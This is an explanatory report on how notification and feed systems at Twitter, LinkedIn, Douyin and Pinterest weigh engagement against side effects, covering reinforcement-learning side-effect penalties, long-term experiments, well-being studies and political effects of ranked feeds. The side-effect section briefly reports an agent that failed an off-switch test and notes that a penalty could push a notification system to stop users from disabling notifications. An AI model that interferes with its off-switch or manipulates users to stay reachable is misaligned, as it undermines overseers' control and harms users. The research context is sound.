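O'Brien and colleagues rewarded Twitter's system only for opened notifications, with no explicit penalty for sending one. The cost came from their model of streaks, in which a person who ignores a notification becomes less likely to open the next. Suppose Twitter expects 2.00 future opens from Juan if it sends nothing now, 2.10 if it sends a notification and he opens it, and 1.95 if he ignores it. These figures are invented and already give less weight to later opens. If *p* is the chance that he opens the current notification, sending it is worth

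p(1 + 2.10) + (1 − p) × 1.95

This exceeds 2.00 only when *p* is above about 4.3%. If an ignored notification reduced future opens further, to 1.85, the threshold would be 12%. Twitter calculated a threshold for each type of user and each length of streak and stored the results in a table, so the live system only had to look them up.

The penalty for an ignored notification rose with the share of the streak pattern that the engineers assumed to be causal. The table shows the results of the 33-day experiment relative to Twitter's hand-made thresholds, and includes the version without thresholds for comparison.

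| Assumed causal share | Daily maximum | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | raised by 2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| 0.4 | unchanged | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| 0.6 | raised by 1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |
| No thresholds | unchanged | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |

All of these changes were statistically significant. With a causal share of 0.2, Twitter sent fewer notifications and still gained daily users, which is strong evidence that its earlier rule had been sending some notifications to the wrong people or at the wrong times. But the experiment changed the daily maximum along with the causal share, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

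The version without thresholds still had the most daily users, about 0.2% more than the best learned version, but it sent 24% more notifications to get them. Twitter could call the learned version better only by judging that the extra users were not worth the extra notifications. Twitter had to make that judgment outside the model, which had no term for interruption or for people disabling notifications. The learned versions didn't significantly change the number of people Twitter could reach.

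LinkedIn's system put a charge on every message. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defined the reward after each decision as

ω₁ × visits before the next decision + ω₂ × predicted chance of a click − ω₃

The last two terms apply only if LinkedIn sends the notification. The penalty ω₃ is the same whether the person welcomes, ignores or resents the message. LinkedIn based its initial weights on past experiments and analyses of how each measure related to its long-term goals. It then trained systems with different weights and compared them. In simulations, raising the weight on visits led to more messages, as expected when the penalty per message stays the same.

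A half-trained system could flood people with notifications, so LinkedIn trained its system on a week of logged decisions from a small share of users, with some decisions made at random. A system trained this way tends to overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the logs, so LinkedIn used conservative Q-learning, which lowers those estimates.

The live test compared the new system with an older one that used a refined version of the threshold rule derived above. Without the correction, the new system sent 7.72% more notifications than the old one, CTR fell by 7.79% and weekly users fell by 0.69%. With the correction, it sent 1.73% fewer notifications, CTR rose by 2.26%, sessions rose by 0.24% and weekly users rose by 0.18%. LinkedIn then introduced the corrected version for all users. A penalty for sending is therefore not enough if the system overestimates the benefit of messages.

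### Changing the price without retraining

If the weights are part of the training, changing them means retraining the system. Two newer systems avoid this by using decision transformers, models that learn from past records which actions tend to lead to which results. Engineers can then specify the result they want while the system is running.

*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkedIn's version, which keeps clicks, visits and a penalty for the number of messages as separate quantities instead of adding them up in advance. Engineers set a target for each, such as the 70th percentile of what the model predicts for someone in that situation. In live tests, setting a higher percentile for clicks raised the actual click-through rate. The system can send a push notification, update the number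 on the app's icon or do nothing.

In one-week tests, each on 2% of users, the best version increased sessions by 0.72% and reduced notifications by 1.68% compared with LinkedIn's earlier system based on conservative Q-learning. Click-through rate didn't change significantly. The new system also used much more information about each user, which the older method couldn't handle reliably. Some of the improvement may have come from this information rather than from the new way of setting targets.

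Douyin's system, described in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, has a single adjustable price. It maximises the sum of

positive reward − λ × negative reward

The model receives a positive reward when a person becomes active and a negative reward for harms such as the person disabling notifications. During training, the engineers gave the model random values between 0 and 1 for λ, the weight on the negative reward, so that it learned how the best decision depends on λ. They can then change λ in live use. The system also chooses when to consider each person again, instead of checking everybody at fixed intervals.

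In a 14-day test against Douyin's previous system, active days rose by 0.28% and the number of people who withdrew permission for notifications fell by 1.91%. Computation fell by 79%, mostly because a small model discarded unpromising opportunities before the compute-heavy ranking began. In a separate analysis of the component that chooses when to send notifications, the share arriving within 20 minutes of the last one fell by 36%. The fall in withdrawn permissions is more direct evidence of a better experience than a rise in CTR, but the paper reports only relative changes, so we can't tell how many people it represents.

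Feeds can account for later effects in their objective in a similar way. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates a recommendation's long-term value from people's behaviour soon after it. The reward includes negative terms for kinds of engagement that predict poor results later. These terms are more flexible than a penalty for one button, such as "see less", but they can only cover patterns that Pinterest has already linked to a bad outcome.

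### Penalties for effects that nobody listed

Engineers can't write a term in the objective for every possible harm, so reinforcement learning researchers have looked for a general penalty that would discourage side effects without a list of them. They have mostly tested the idea in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) moves between squares.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a fixed constraint would be too blunt. An agent crossing a room should avoid breaking a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would prevent the omelette too. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward:

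total reward = task reward − β × distance from a baseline

With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

The effect of a side-effect penalty depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes made by anyone else. In one test, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes it away because eating it would be irreversible. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, it collects a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt, then puts the vase back because it would have broken without the agent's help.

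Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, then tracking the consequences of both. Notification systems that estimate incremental value make much the same comparison, but they usually measure only extra visits, while a side-effect penalty covers many kinds of change.

The penalty also depends on how change is measured. A simple penalty for making the baseline unreachable is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages, across all possible states of the world, how much harder the action has made them to reach. Combined with the step-by-step baseline, it prevented the unwanted behaviour in the three gridworlds where Krakovna and colleagues tested that baseline. But the exact method requires comparing every pair of states, which they say is impractical in anything more complex than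 a gridworld, so it couldn't run on a feed with billions of items.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related method called attainable utility preservation. It measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

adjusted reward = R − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| ÷ scale

R is the reward for the task. Each Qᵢ is the best result the agent could achieve on another goal *i*, either after acting or after doing nothing. The scale keeps the penalty comparable across situations. An action that wrecks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so it gets a large penalty even if nobody listed the equipment as something to protect.

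Surprisingly, the other goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. One version of the agent still failed a test of whether it would leave its off-switch alone, because the step-by-step comparison missed a delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later reported that a single random goal could be enough in more complex simulations. It mentions recommenders that radicalise their users as one of the harms such research is meant to prevent, but its experiments don't test that case.

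These methods also need an action that counts as doing nothing, such as a notification system staying silent. A feed has no such action, because it has to show Juan something once he opens the app, and anything it shows may influence him.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) penalises a recommender for moving users away from "safe shifts", changes in preference that seem acceptable. Shifts are compared with baselines that include the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have after random recommendations. The method estimates from user behaviour how preferences change, predicts the effect of a new recommender before launch and uses that prediction as a penalty in training.

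In simulations, recommenders with the penalty stayed significantly closer to safe preference shifts than those without it. Applying the penalty to real people would be harder, because nobody can observe their preferences directly and the method needs a model of how preferences lead to choices. If that model is wrong, the penalty may apply to harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Someone also has to decide which shifts are safe, since a person who learns to enjoy opera through a feed has moved away from their initial preferences but may welcome the change.

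### Choosing the price

A team using any of these methods still has to decide how much a side effect matters. In the ten-message example, the app sent four messages with a penalty of 0.022 visits per message. It would send nine if the penalty were halved and two if it were doubled. A team that underestimated the penalty by half would therefore send more than twice as many messages, even if all its other predictions were perfect.

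Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers truly wanted, which was hidden from the agent. This is reasonable in a gridworld, but a platform that could measure its users' true interests could optimise for them directly and would have much less need for a penalty. Turner and colleagues found in their tests that any λ above 1 stopped the agent from finishing its task, while a very small λ let side effects return. They suggest lowering λ gradually until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method provides no principled way to choose λ for a particular safety target, and no guarantee on how often the agent will exceed that target.

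Companies can set the penalties for side effects by experiment, but the metrics they use then determine the result. Twitter, LinkedIn and Douyin mainly measured visits, clicks, active users and disabled notifications. These metrics reveal harms that make people less active, which the company has a commercial reason to prevent. They reveal little about harm to someone who loses sleep but keeps opening the app. LinkedIn's penalty on every message accounts for that harm to some extent, but LinkedIn based the size of the penalty on its own goals, not on how much an interruption harms the recipient.

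General side-effect penalties can have the same gap. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that some count only how an action affects the agent's own future abilities, although an effect that is good for one party may be bad for another. Such a penalty would lead a notification system to try to keep Juan from disabling notifications. It would give the system no reason to avoid making him check his phone every ten minutes, since that would make him easier to reach.

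Penalizing one side effect can also shift the harm elsewhere. If an app's objective penalizes push notifications but not emails, and the system controls both, it may send users fewer notifications but more emails.

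## What happens when people receive fewer notifications?

Most of the live tests behind these penalties lasted one to five weeks, which is too short to show whether people who get fewer notifications eventually come back on their own. The tests also included no questions about how the change felt. A few companies have run longer tests, and psychologists have silenced people's phones and asked them how it felt.

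### Facebook's year-long test

Cutting notifications removes reminders, so visits usually fall at once. Facebook's data scientists suspected the fall might be temporary, because people who liked the app more should eventually use it more. They ran a year-long experiment in which one group received only a few notifications, favouring those they predicted people would rate five out of five in a survey.

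*Notifications: why less is more*, a 2022 post on the company blog *Analytics at Meta*, describes an experiment in which one group of Facebook users received fewer notifications. Their visits fell at first, then slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than the control group. The post reports that satisfaction also rose, and attributes the increased use to people opening the app more often of their own accord because they were disrupted less.

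A short test could miss an eventual rise in visits, as an invented example shows. People visit ten times a week, three times because of a notification and seven times unprompted. Cutting notifications removes two of the prompted visits. Unprompted visits then climb from 7 towards 9.5, closing half of the remaining gap each month. Total visits are about 13% lower after two weeks, return to their original level after about ten weeks, and are 5% above it at the end of the year.

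Facebook's real figures could be very different. The description of the test comes from the company itself, and the passages that others have quoted from it give no effect sizes, so a final gain of 0.1% or 5% would fit equally well. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also cites the test without figures, and it describes the outcome as time spent rather than visits.

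People in the test group got fewer notifications, and the ones they still got were more relevant, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A third possible explanation is that fewer of them disabled notifications than in the control group, so Facebook could still notify more of them as time went on.

The shorter tests of Instagram's digests by Meta (2022) and of Twitter's notifications by O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies can drop their least useful messages with little loss of engagement. In all three cases, the company used predictions to choose which messages to drop, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if an app cut messages at random.

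### How people learn to ignore a channel

Facebook's explanation depends on people changing their habits over months. Google's search advertising team showed that people change their habits with ads, and worked out how to measure the change. People become less inclined to click on ads in general after seeing poor ones, and more inclined to after seeing good ones. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls these effects ads blindness and ads sightedness.

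A long A/B test doesn't isolate this learning. Suppose one group sees four ads on each results page and another sees two. The groups will click at different rates from the first day because the pages differ. By the third month, what people have learned will have changed that difference, but so will the seasons and other changes to the site. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that they couldn't separate these effects with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

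Their first addition was a period after the test in which both groups see identical pages. Any difference that remains must come from what people saw before. If people who used to see two ads now click on 5.0% of them, and people who used to see four click on 4.6%, then the extra ads have made people 8% less likely to click. (These figures are invented.)

This gives no answer until the test is over, which can take months. Google therefore added another group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally saw two ads, and showed them four for that day only. They saw the same page as the people who had been seeing four ads for weeks, but their habits came from seeing two. Comparing the two groups each day shows the learning while the test is still running.

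Google tried this with ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly along the curve

learned change after *t* days = L(1 − e^(−rt))

L is the eventual change and r is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. What people learned depended on the quality of the ads they had seen, which Google measured by how relevant the ads were and how good their landing pages were.

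Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over about two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, although they give no revenue figures. Fewer ads could still get as many clicks. If the two best ads on a page get 80% of the clicks, removing the other two leaves the total unchanged once people become 25% more likely to click on the ones that remain.

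Google tracked browsers with cookies, small files that many people delete, so the people who stayed in a three-month test may have been unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues doubted that this explained their results, because it wouldn't explain why ad quality predicted the change so reliably.

The same design could show whether people who ignore several notifications in a row have learned to do so or are just having a busy week, a question Twitter's engineers left open. A company could randomly assign people to get either ten or four notifications a day for three months, then send everyone four. If the group that had been getting ten then opened a smaller share, busy weeks couldn't explain the difference, because random assignment would have spread them evenly between the groups. The company would have to count people who had disabled notifications as not opening them, or the most annoyed people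 would drop out of the comparison.

Lost attention is easier to win back with ads than with notifications. Someone who has learned to ignore search ads still uses search and can notice when the ads improve, but someone who has disabled notifications won't see better ones.

### Do long tests often overturn short ones?

Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that an effect rarely changes direction after the first few weeks. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, teams would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft's researchers looked for experiments in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none. The experts also thought that published work makes reversals look more common than they are, because reversals are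 more interesting to write about.

Facebook's test is therefore an exception, though perhaps not a surprising one. The experts agreed that reversals are more likely when a company changes the weight it gives to quality or relevance, as Facebook did when it kept only the best notifications.

Pinterest's test of badges, the numbers on an app's icon, is closer to the usual pattern. The test ran for more than a year. Badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. So a reminder can keep bringing people back for a long time. But a team that valued badges by their early effect would have set that value almost three times too high and accepted too many side effects as a result.

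Effects can also grow over time. The music service Pandora tested different numbers of audio ads for nearly two years and found that effects after one year could be more than double those after two months.

The experts' conclusion calls for caution because, as they said themselves, systematic public evidence is scarce and few companies run long tests. Teams also tend to stop a test early if the first results are very bad, such as a large fall in visits after a cut in notifications, so nobody learns whether those results would have recovered.

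One participant described how notifications can make the short-term metrics that companies use in place of long tests unreliable. A team might notice that past changes that raised activity at seven days also raised it at 60 days. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, activity at seven days will rise but no longer predict much about activity at 60 days.

### People who come back only when reminded

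All these results are averages, and an average can hide a change in who is visiting. LinkedIn has looked for such changes across thousands of its experiments. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe how it measures inequality between members with the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare incomes:

A = 1 − (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ (mean of x)

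Here x is the number of visits each member makes, and ε sets how much the company dislikes inequality. In this version, ε can't be 1. The index is 0 if everyone visits equally often. LinkedIn chooses ε by asking people to imagine they run a company where half of the users make 95% of the million weekly visits, and to say how many visits they would give up to bring that share down to 70%.

If ε is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 − (mean of √x)² ÷ (mean of x). Suppose Juan visits an app nine times a week and Saanvi visits once. The mean of the square roots is 2, and the mean number of visits is 5, so the index is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The app then sends fewer notifications. Juan is less annoyed and visits ten times, while Saanvi forgets about the app and stops visiting. The average is still five visits, so an ordinary A/B test would show no effect, but the index has risen to 0.5.

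LinkedIn found that notifications have a strong effect on this kind of inequality, because they bring the least engaged members back to the site. In one experiment, the company sent new members one or two push notifications in their first week that suggested ways to build a network. Many had previously received none. Average engagement rose and inequality fell, mainly because the messages helped the members most likely to give up on the site.

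Inequality also fell when LinkedIn sent fewer notifications to its most engaged members. If 55 people react to someone's post, LinkedIn can send 55 notifications, or one for the first reaction, another for the tenth and so on. Grouping reactions this way mostly affected people who were already very active. Both results support sending more to some people and less to others, as Pinterest did with its emails, rather than cutting everyone's notifications by the same amount.

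LinkedIn's clearest example of a useful notification is an alert that tells active job seekers about a suitable opening within minutes of its posting. The alert increased job-related activity, and engagement rose more among members with weak networks, who were less likely to hear about the job from someone they knew. People also tend not to apply once they see that many others have, so an early alert made them more likely to try. LinkedIn multiplied the published results by a random number for confidentiality, so they show the direction of the effects but not their size.

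Saint-Jacques and colleagues also give no figures for their general finding about the least engaged members. More visits don't always benefit people. Hearing early about a job probably helps someone who is looking for one, but a person who visits LinkedIn twice a year may be content with that. Still, the finding shows that a good average result, such as Facebook's, might not hold for people who used to come back only when the app reminded them. Facebook's data scientists may have checked for this, but the published results don't separate users by how active they were.

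### What an alert does to concentration

Researchers have to measure attention or ask people how they feel to find out whether they are better off, because counting visits can't tell them this. They have mostly studied all the notifications on a phone together.

In *Cutting the Cruft from the Toasts*, Murdock analysed data at Amazon and found that the median user received five notifications an hour across phones and computers, and a quarter of users received at least 17. People clicked on fewer than 5% of the pop-up notifications in the sample, and the sources that sent notifications most often got the least engagement.

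Receiving a notification can distract people and hurt their performance, whether or not they attend to it. Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert showed this in a controlled test in 2015, according to *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2017).

In *Attention hijacked*, Hippolyte Fournier and colleagues measured how long the distraction from a notification lasts. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*. The researchers gave 180 university students a Stroop task, in which people must name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring what the word says, such as "blue" in red letters. Notifications appeared on the screen during the task. The researchers told 60 students that the notifications came from their own phones, showed another 60 realistic notifications belonging to somebody else, and showed the last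 60 blurred notifications with no readable text.

A notification slowed people down for about seven seconds. This happened in all three groups, so even a meaningless pop-up was distracting, but the effect was largest for students who thought the messages were theirs. Among those students, it was larger still for messages they badly wanted to read.

The students received more than 100 notifications a day on average, which at seven seconds each comes to about 12 minutes. The work lost is less than that, because the students slowed down rather than stopped, and most alerts don't arrive in the middle of a demanding task. But nobody in the experiment could pick up the phone and spend ten minutes on it, which is often the larger interruption.

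Students who received more notifications and checked their phones more often in daily life were also more distracted in the test, while total screen time was a poor predictor of distraction. Frequent alerts may make people easier to distract, but people who are easily distracted may also check their phones more and leave more alerts switched on.

Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) asked 221 people at a university to spend one week with phone alerts on and the phone within reach, and another with alerts off and the phone out of sight. People reported more inattention and hyperactivity in the week with alerts. Because the phone was also out of sight in the week without them, notifications may account for only part of the difference.

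### Three deliveries a day, or none

It doesn't follow that people are best off with no notifications at all. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, compared several ways of reducing them. They recruited 237 smartphone owners in India, and an app they had built took over the notifications on each phone. After a normal week, they assigned people at random to one of four conditions for two weeks:

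- notifications as usual
- a batch every hour
- a batch three times a day, at 9am, 3pm and 9pm
- no notifications

People could still open any app to look for messages. Each evening, they rated their day on scales from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with the usual notifications.

| Today I felt… | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
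| interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39* | 2.32* | 2.07* |
| able to concentrate easily | 4.55 | 4.86 | 5.18* | 4.83 |
| productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94* | 4.50 |
| stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42* | 2.94 |
| anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17* |
| I was missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62* | 3.47* |

Getting notifications in three batches a day gave the best results for concentration, productivity and stress. People in that group also unlocked their phones about a third less often than those who got notifications as usual. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but changed little else, so a predictable schedule isn't enough by itself. Getting no notifications reduced interruptions the most, but people didn't concentrate significantly better, and they were more anxious.

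Fitz and colleagues compared three groups with the control group on 28 measures, without correcting for the 84 comparisons this involved. About four would be significant by chance. They found 19 significant differences, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although any single result could still be due to chance. They also excluded 108 people who had completed too few of the daily surveys. This probably didn't bias the comparison, because those people were spread fairly evenly across the conditions, but the results describe people willing to tolerate the app.

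Pielot and Rello had earlier asked 30 volunteers, mostly office workers and students, to switch off every alert on every device for a working day, including alerts for phone calls. Each volunteer also had a normal day for comparison, and half had the normal day first. All the volunteers rated their agreement with various statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

Without notifications, people felt more productive (3.9 vs. 3.4) and less distracted (1.9 vs. 2.6). They also worried more about missing notifications (2.9 vs. 1.8) and felt less connected to their social group (3.1 vs. 3.9). Average stress was the same (2.0), but reactions varied widely. One person felt "liberated", while another left the phone's screen on to avoid missing a message from a friend who would be angry.

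Pielot and Rello planned a week-long study but shortened it to a day because many people refused to take part. Afterwards, 22 of the 30 participants said they would change how they managed notifications. Two years later, 13 of them had done what they planned and another four had partly done it. Few people normally change these settings, so this suggests that many participants had been getting alerts they didn't want but hadn't got around to switching off.

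The newest trial of switching off notifications found less benefit. *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) tested a week without notifications in a randomised trial of 205 people. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recorded phone use automatically. People checked their phones as often as before and spent as long on them. They felt no more productive, no less distracted and no more in control, and their fear of missing out rose. The only improvement was that checking the phone felt less like a habit and more like a choice.

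### Why the findings differ

These results conflict less than they seem to. Dekker and colleagues removed every notification, and the group with no notifications in the trial by Fitz and colleagues didn't become more productive or concentrate better either. Fear of missing out also increased in both trials. The benefits appeared in the group that still got notifications, but only three times a day.

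The productivity gain that Pielot and Rello measured is the exception. Their study was much smaller and lasted one day, and all participants knew which day was meant to be quiet. Knowing this may have made them feel more productive or work harder. A real effect on the first day may also wear off by the end of a week.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether people check their phones more without notifications. Pielot and Rello's volunteers said they checked for missed notifications more often on the day without alerts. But they were also slightly more likely to say they had forgotten to check for long periods, so some people probably checked more and others less. In the two larger trials, which recorded phone use automatically, checking did not change significantly when people received no notifications. Only people who received notifications in batches unlocked their phones less.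 This may be because someone who knows that the next batch arrives at 3pm can leave the phone alone until then, while someone waiting for a message without alerts has a reason to keep looking.

Being able to choose when to disconnect may also matter. The app in the trial by Fitz and colleagues didn't let people change their settings, and the researchers suspect that this added to the anxiety of those who received no notifications. AlphaGalileo's *Digital media breaks can improve well-being* reports on an observational study of people who disconnected when they wanted to. When they were offline more than usual, they felt more energetic and more connected to others, whereas Pielot and Rello's volunteers had felt less connected. The improvements were small and faded within two or three hours. The breaks weren't randomly assigned, so people may have put down the phone to see a friend and felt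 better because of that.

The biggest reason is probably what the missing notifications contained, since most of the notifications people got on their phones came from messaging apps. Several of Pielot and Rello's volunteers missed something that mattered to them, such as a group's plan to sign a birthday card, and slow replies annoyed some volunteers' friends. When the volunteers later decided which notifications to keep, they often kept the ones for messages from people and dropped the ones from group chats or other apps.

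This limits what we can learn from the trials about the systems described earlier. According to Meta, the AI system behind Instagram's notifications chooses which posts and activity to tell people about, but it doesn't handle notifications about direct messages, comments or requests to connect. An app could therefore stop sending most of its algorithmically chosen notifications and still notify people about every message from a friend. The anxiety and loneliness that people reported when they received no notifications are poor evidence against such a cut.

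The benefits may not carry over in full either, because none of these trials removed only the notifications chosen by an algorithm while leaving personal messages alone. Facebook's experiment came closest, but its published results cover usage and satisfaction with Facebook, not sleep, stress or concentration.

A single app also sends only a small share of the notifications people receive. In an earlier study cited by Pielot and Rello, people got about 64 a day. If an app that sent five of those stopped, people would still get more than 90% of their notifications. Removing all notifications for a week didn't make Dekker's participants feel less distracted, so removing five a day probably wouldn't produce an improvement that people would notice or that a survey of a few hundred people could detect.

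A small effect can still matter when a company decides how much to penalize each message its system sends. At seven seconds each, five fewer notifications a day would spare a person 35 seconds of slower thinking, or almost a million hours a day across 100 million users. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the seven seconds were measured during a demanding task, with messages that students thought were for them. A promotional notification would probably distract people for less time than a message from a friend, but they also have less reason to want it.

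## Do engagement-ranked feeds harm their users?

A notification may cost someone a few seconds, but people can spend hours in the feed it leads to. Critics say that ranking feeds by predicted engagement harms users in three ways:

- It shows them posts they don't value.
- It changes their political attitudes.
- It makes them unhappier, or makes it harder for them to stop.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A user might dislike half the posts in a feed without changing their opinions, or enjoy every post and still regret the lost sleep.

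Most of the studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.05 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and an effect of 0.5 SD moves them to the 69th.

### Do people value what ranked feeds show them?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's feed with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

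| Participants' judgement | Ranked tweets compared with chronological tweets |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
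| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, and the tweets made them happier as well as angrier. The slight preference and the added happiness count in the ranking's favour, but a chronological feed is easy to beat because its posts aren't selected for quality. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The ranking therefore increased engagement but barely improved how well the feed matched what people said they wanted, and they wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed.

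Following angry accounts can't by itself explain the difference in anger between Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds, because the chronological tweets came from accounts the same people had chosen to follow. Some of the difference may come from strangers' tweets, which the ranked feed also included.

Milli and colleagues also built each person a third feed from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranked feeds therefore include some hostility that people say they want to see.

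The audit recorded only what Twitter showed people at particular moments in 2023, and X has since replaced the prediction model. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The researchers also used GPT-4, a language model, to label the tweets' emotions and politics. The results were broadly the same, so participants' biases probably don't explain them.

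### Do ranked feeds change political attitudes?

Feeling worse about political opponents just after reading a tweet is different from a lasting change of attitude. Three experiments have tested for changes that last beyond reading a single post, and their results seem at first to disagree.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election, in which consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ranked feed, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change and detected no effect on political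 views or affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party and its supporters).

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed a narrower part of the feed. Their browser extension reordered posts on X for 1,256 American participants in the summer of 2024, without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as polarizing if it expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met this threshold.

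After three days without changes, the researchers moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer of the posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder.

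Both estimates are imprecise. The first has a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. But opposite changes to the feed produced opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects after one week to about three years of change in American polarization, but they didn't test how long the effects lasted. The posts also affected anger by about five points out of 100 in each direction, but only while people were using the feed.

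Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any real effect would be small, but their experiment was too small to rule out a large one. People who saw fewer polarizing posts reshared at a 38% lower rate than the control group (0.46% of posts compared with 0.74%) and also liked a smaller share of posts (4.15% compared with 4.96%). These differences could be noise, but they would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real.

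In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's ranking in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 Americans to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the ranking on and switching it off.

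Switching the ranking on moved people's views on policies and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of people switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on these views (0.02 SD), even though that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their feelings about the other party.

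This asymmetry probably arises because people follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed. Of the people new to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If Juan followed ten political activists he found in his ranked feed, he will keep seeing their posts after he switches to a chronological feed. In a smaller sample, Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks on the ranked feed left people with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds.

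This makes the Facebook and Instagram experiment less reassuring. Its participants had already been using ranked feeds, so earlier ranking had partly shaped the chronological feed they received. A few months without ranking didn't change their attitudes, but years of ranking could still have affected them.

| | Guess and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
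| Platform | Facebook and Instagram | X | X |
| Change to the feed | Ranking switched off | Polarizing posts moved down, or more added | Ranking switched on or off |
| Length | Up to three months | One week | Seven weeks |
| Feelings about the other party | No detectable effect | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder | No detectable effect |
| Views on political issues | No detectable effect | Not reported | 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on, no effect when switched off |

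The treatments differed enough to explain much of the disagreement. Moving polarizing posts down the feed changes one kind of content, while switching to a chronological feed changes many at once. Some of those changes may cancel out, as when Facebook users saw less incivility but more politics. Opinions about current events are also probably easier to change in seven weeks than party loyalty.

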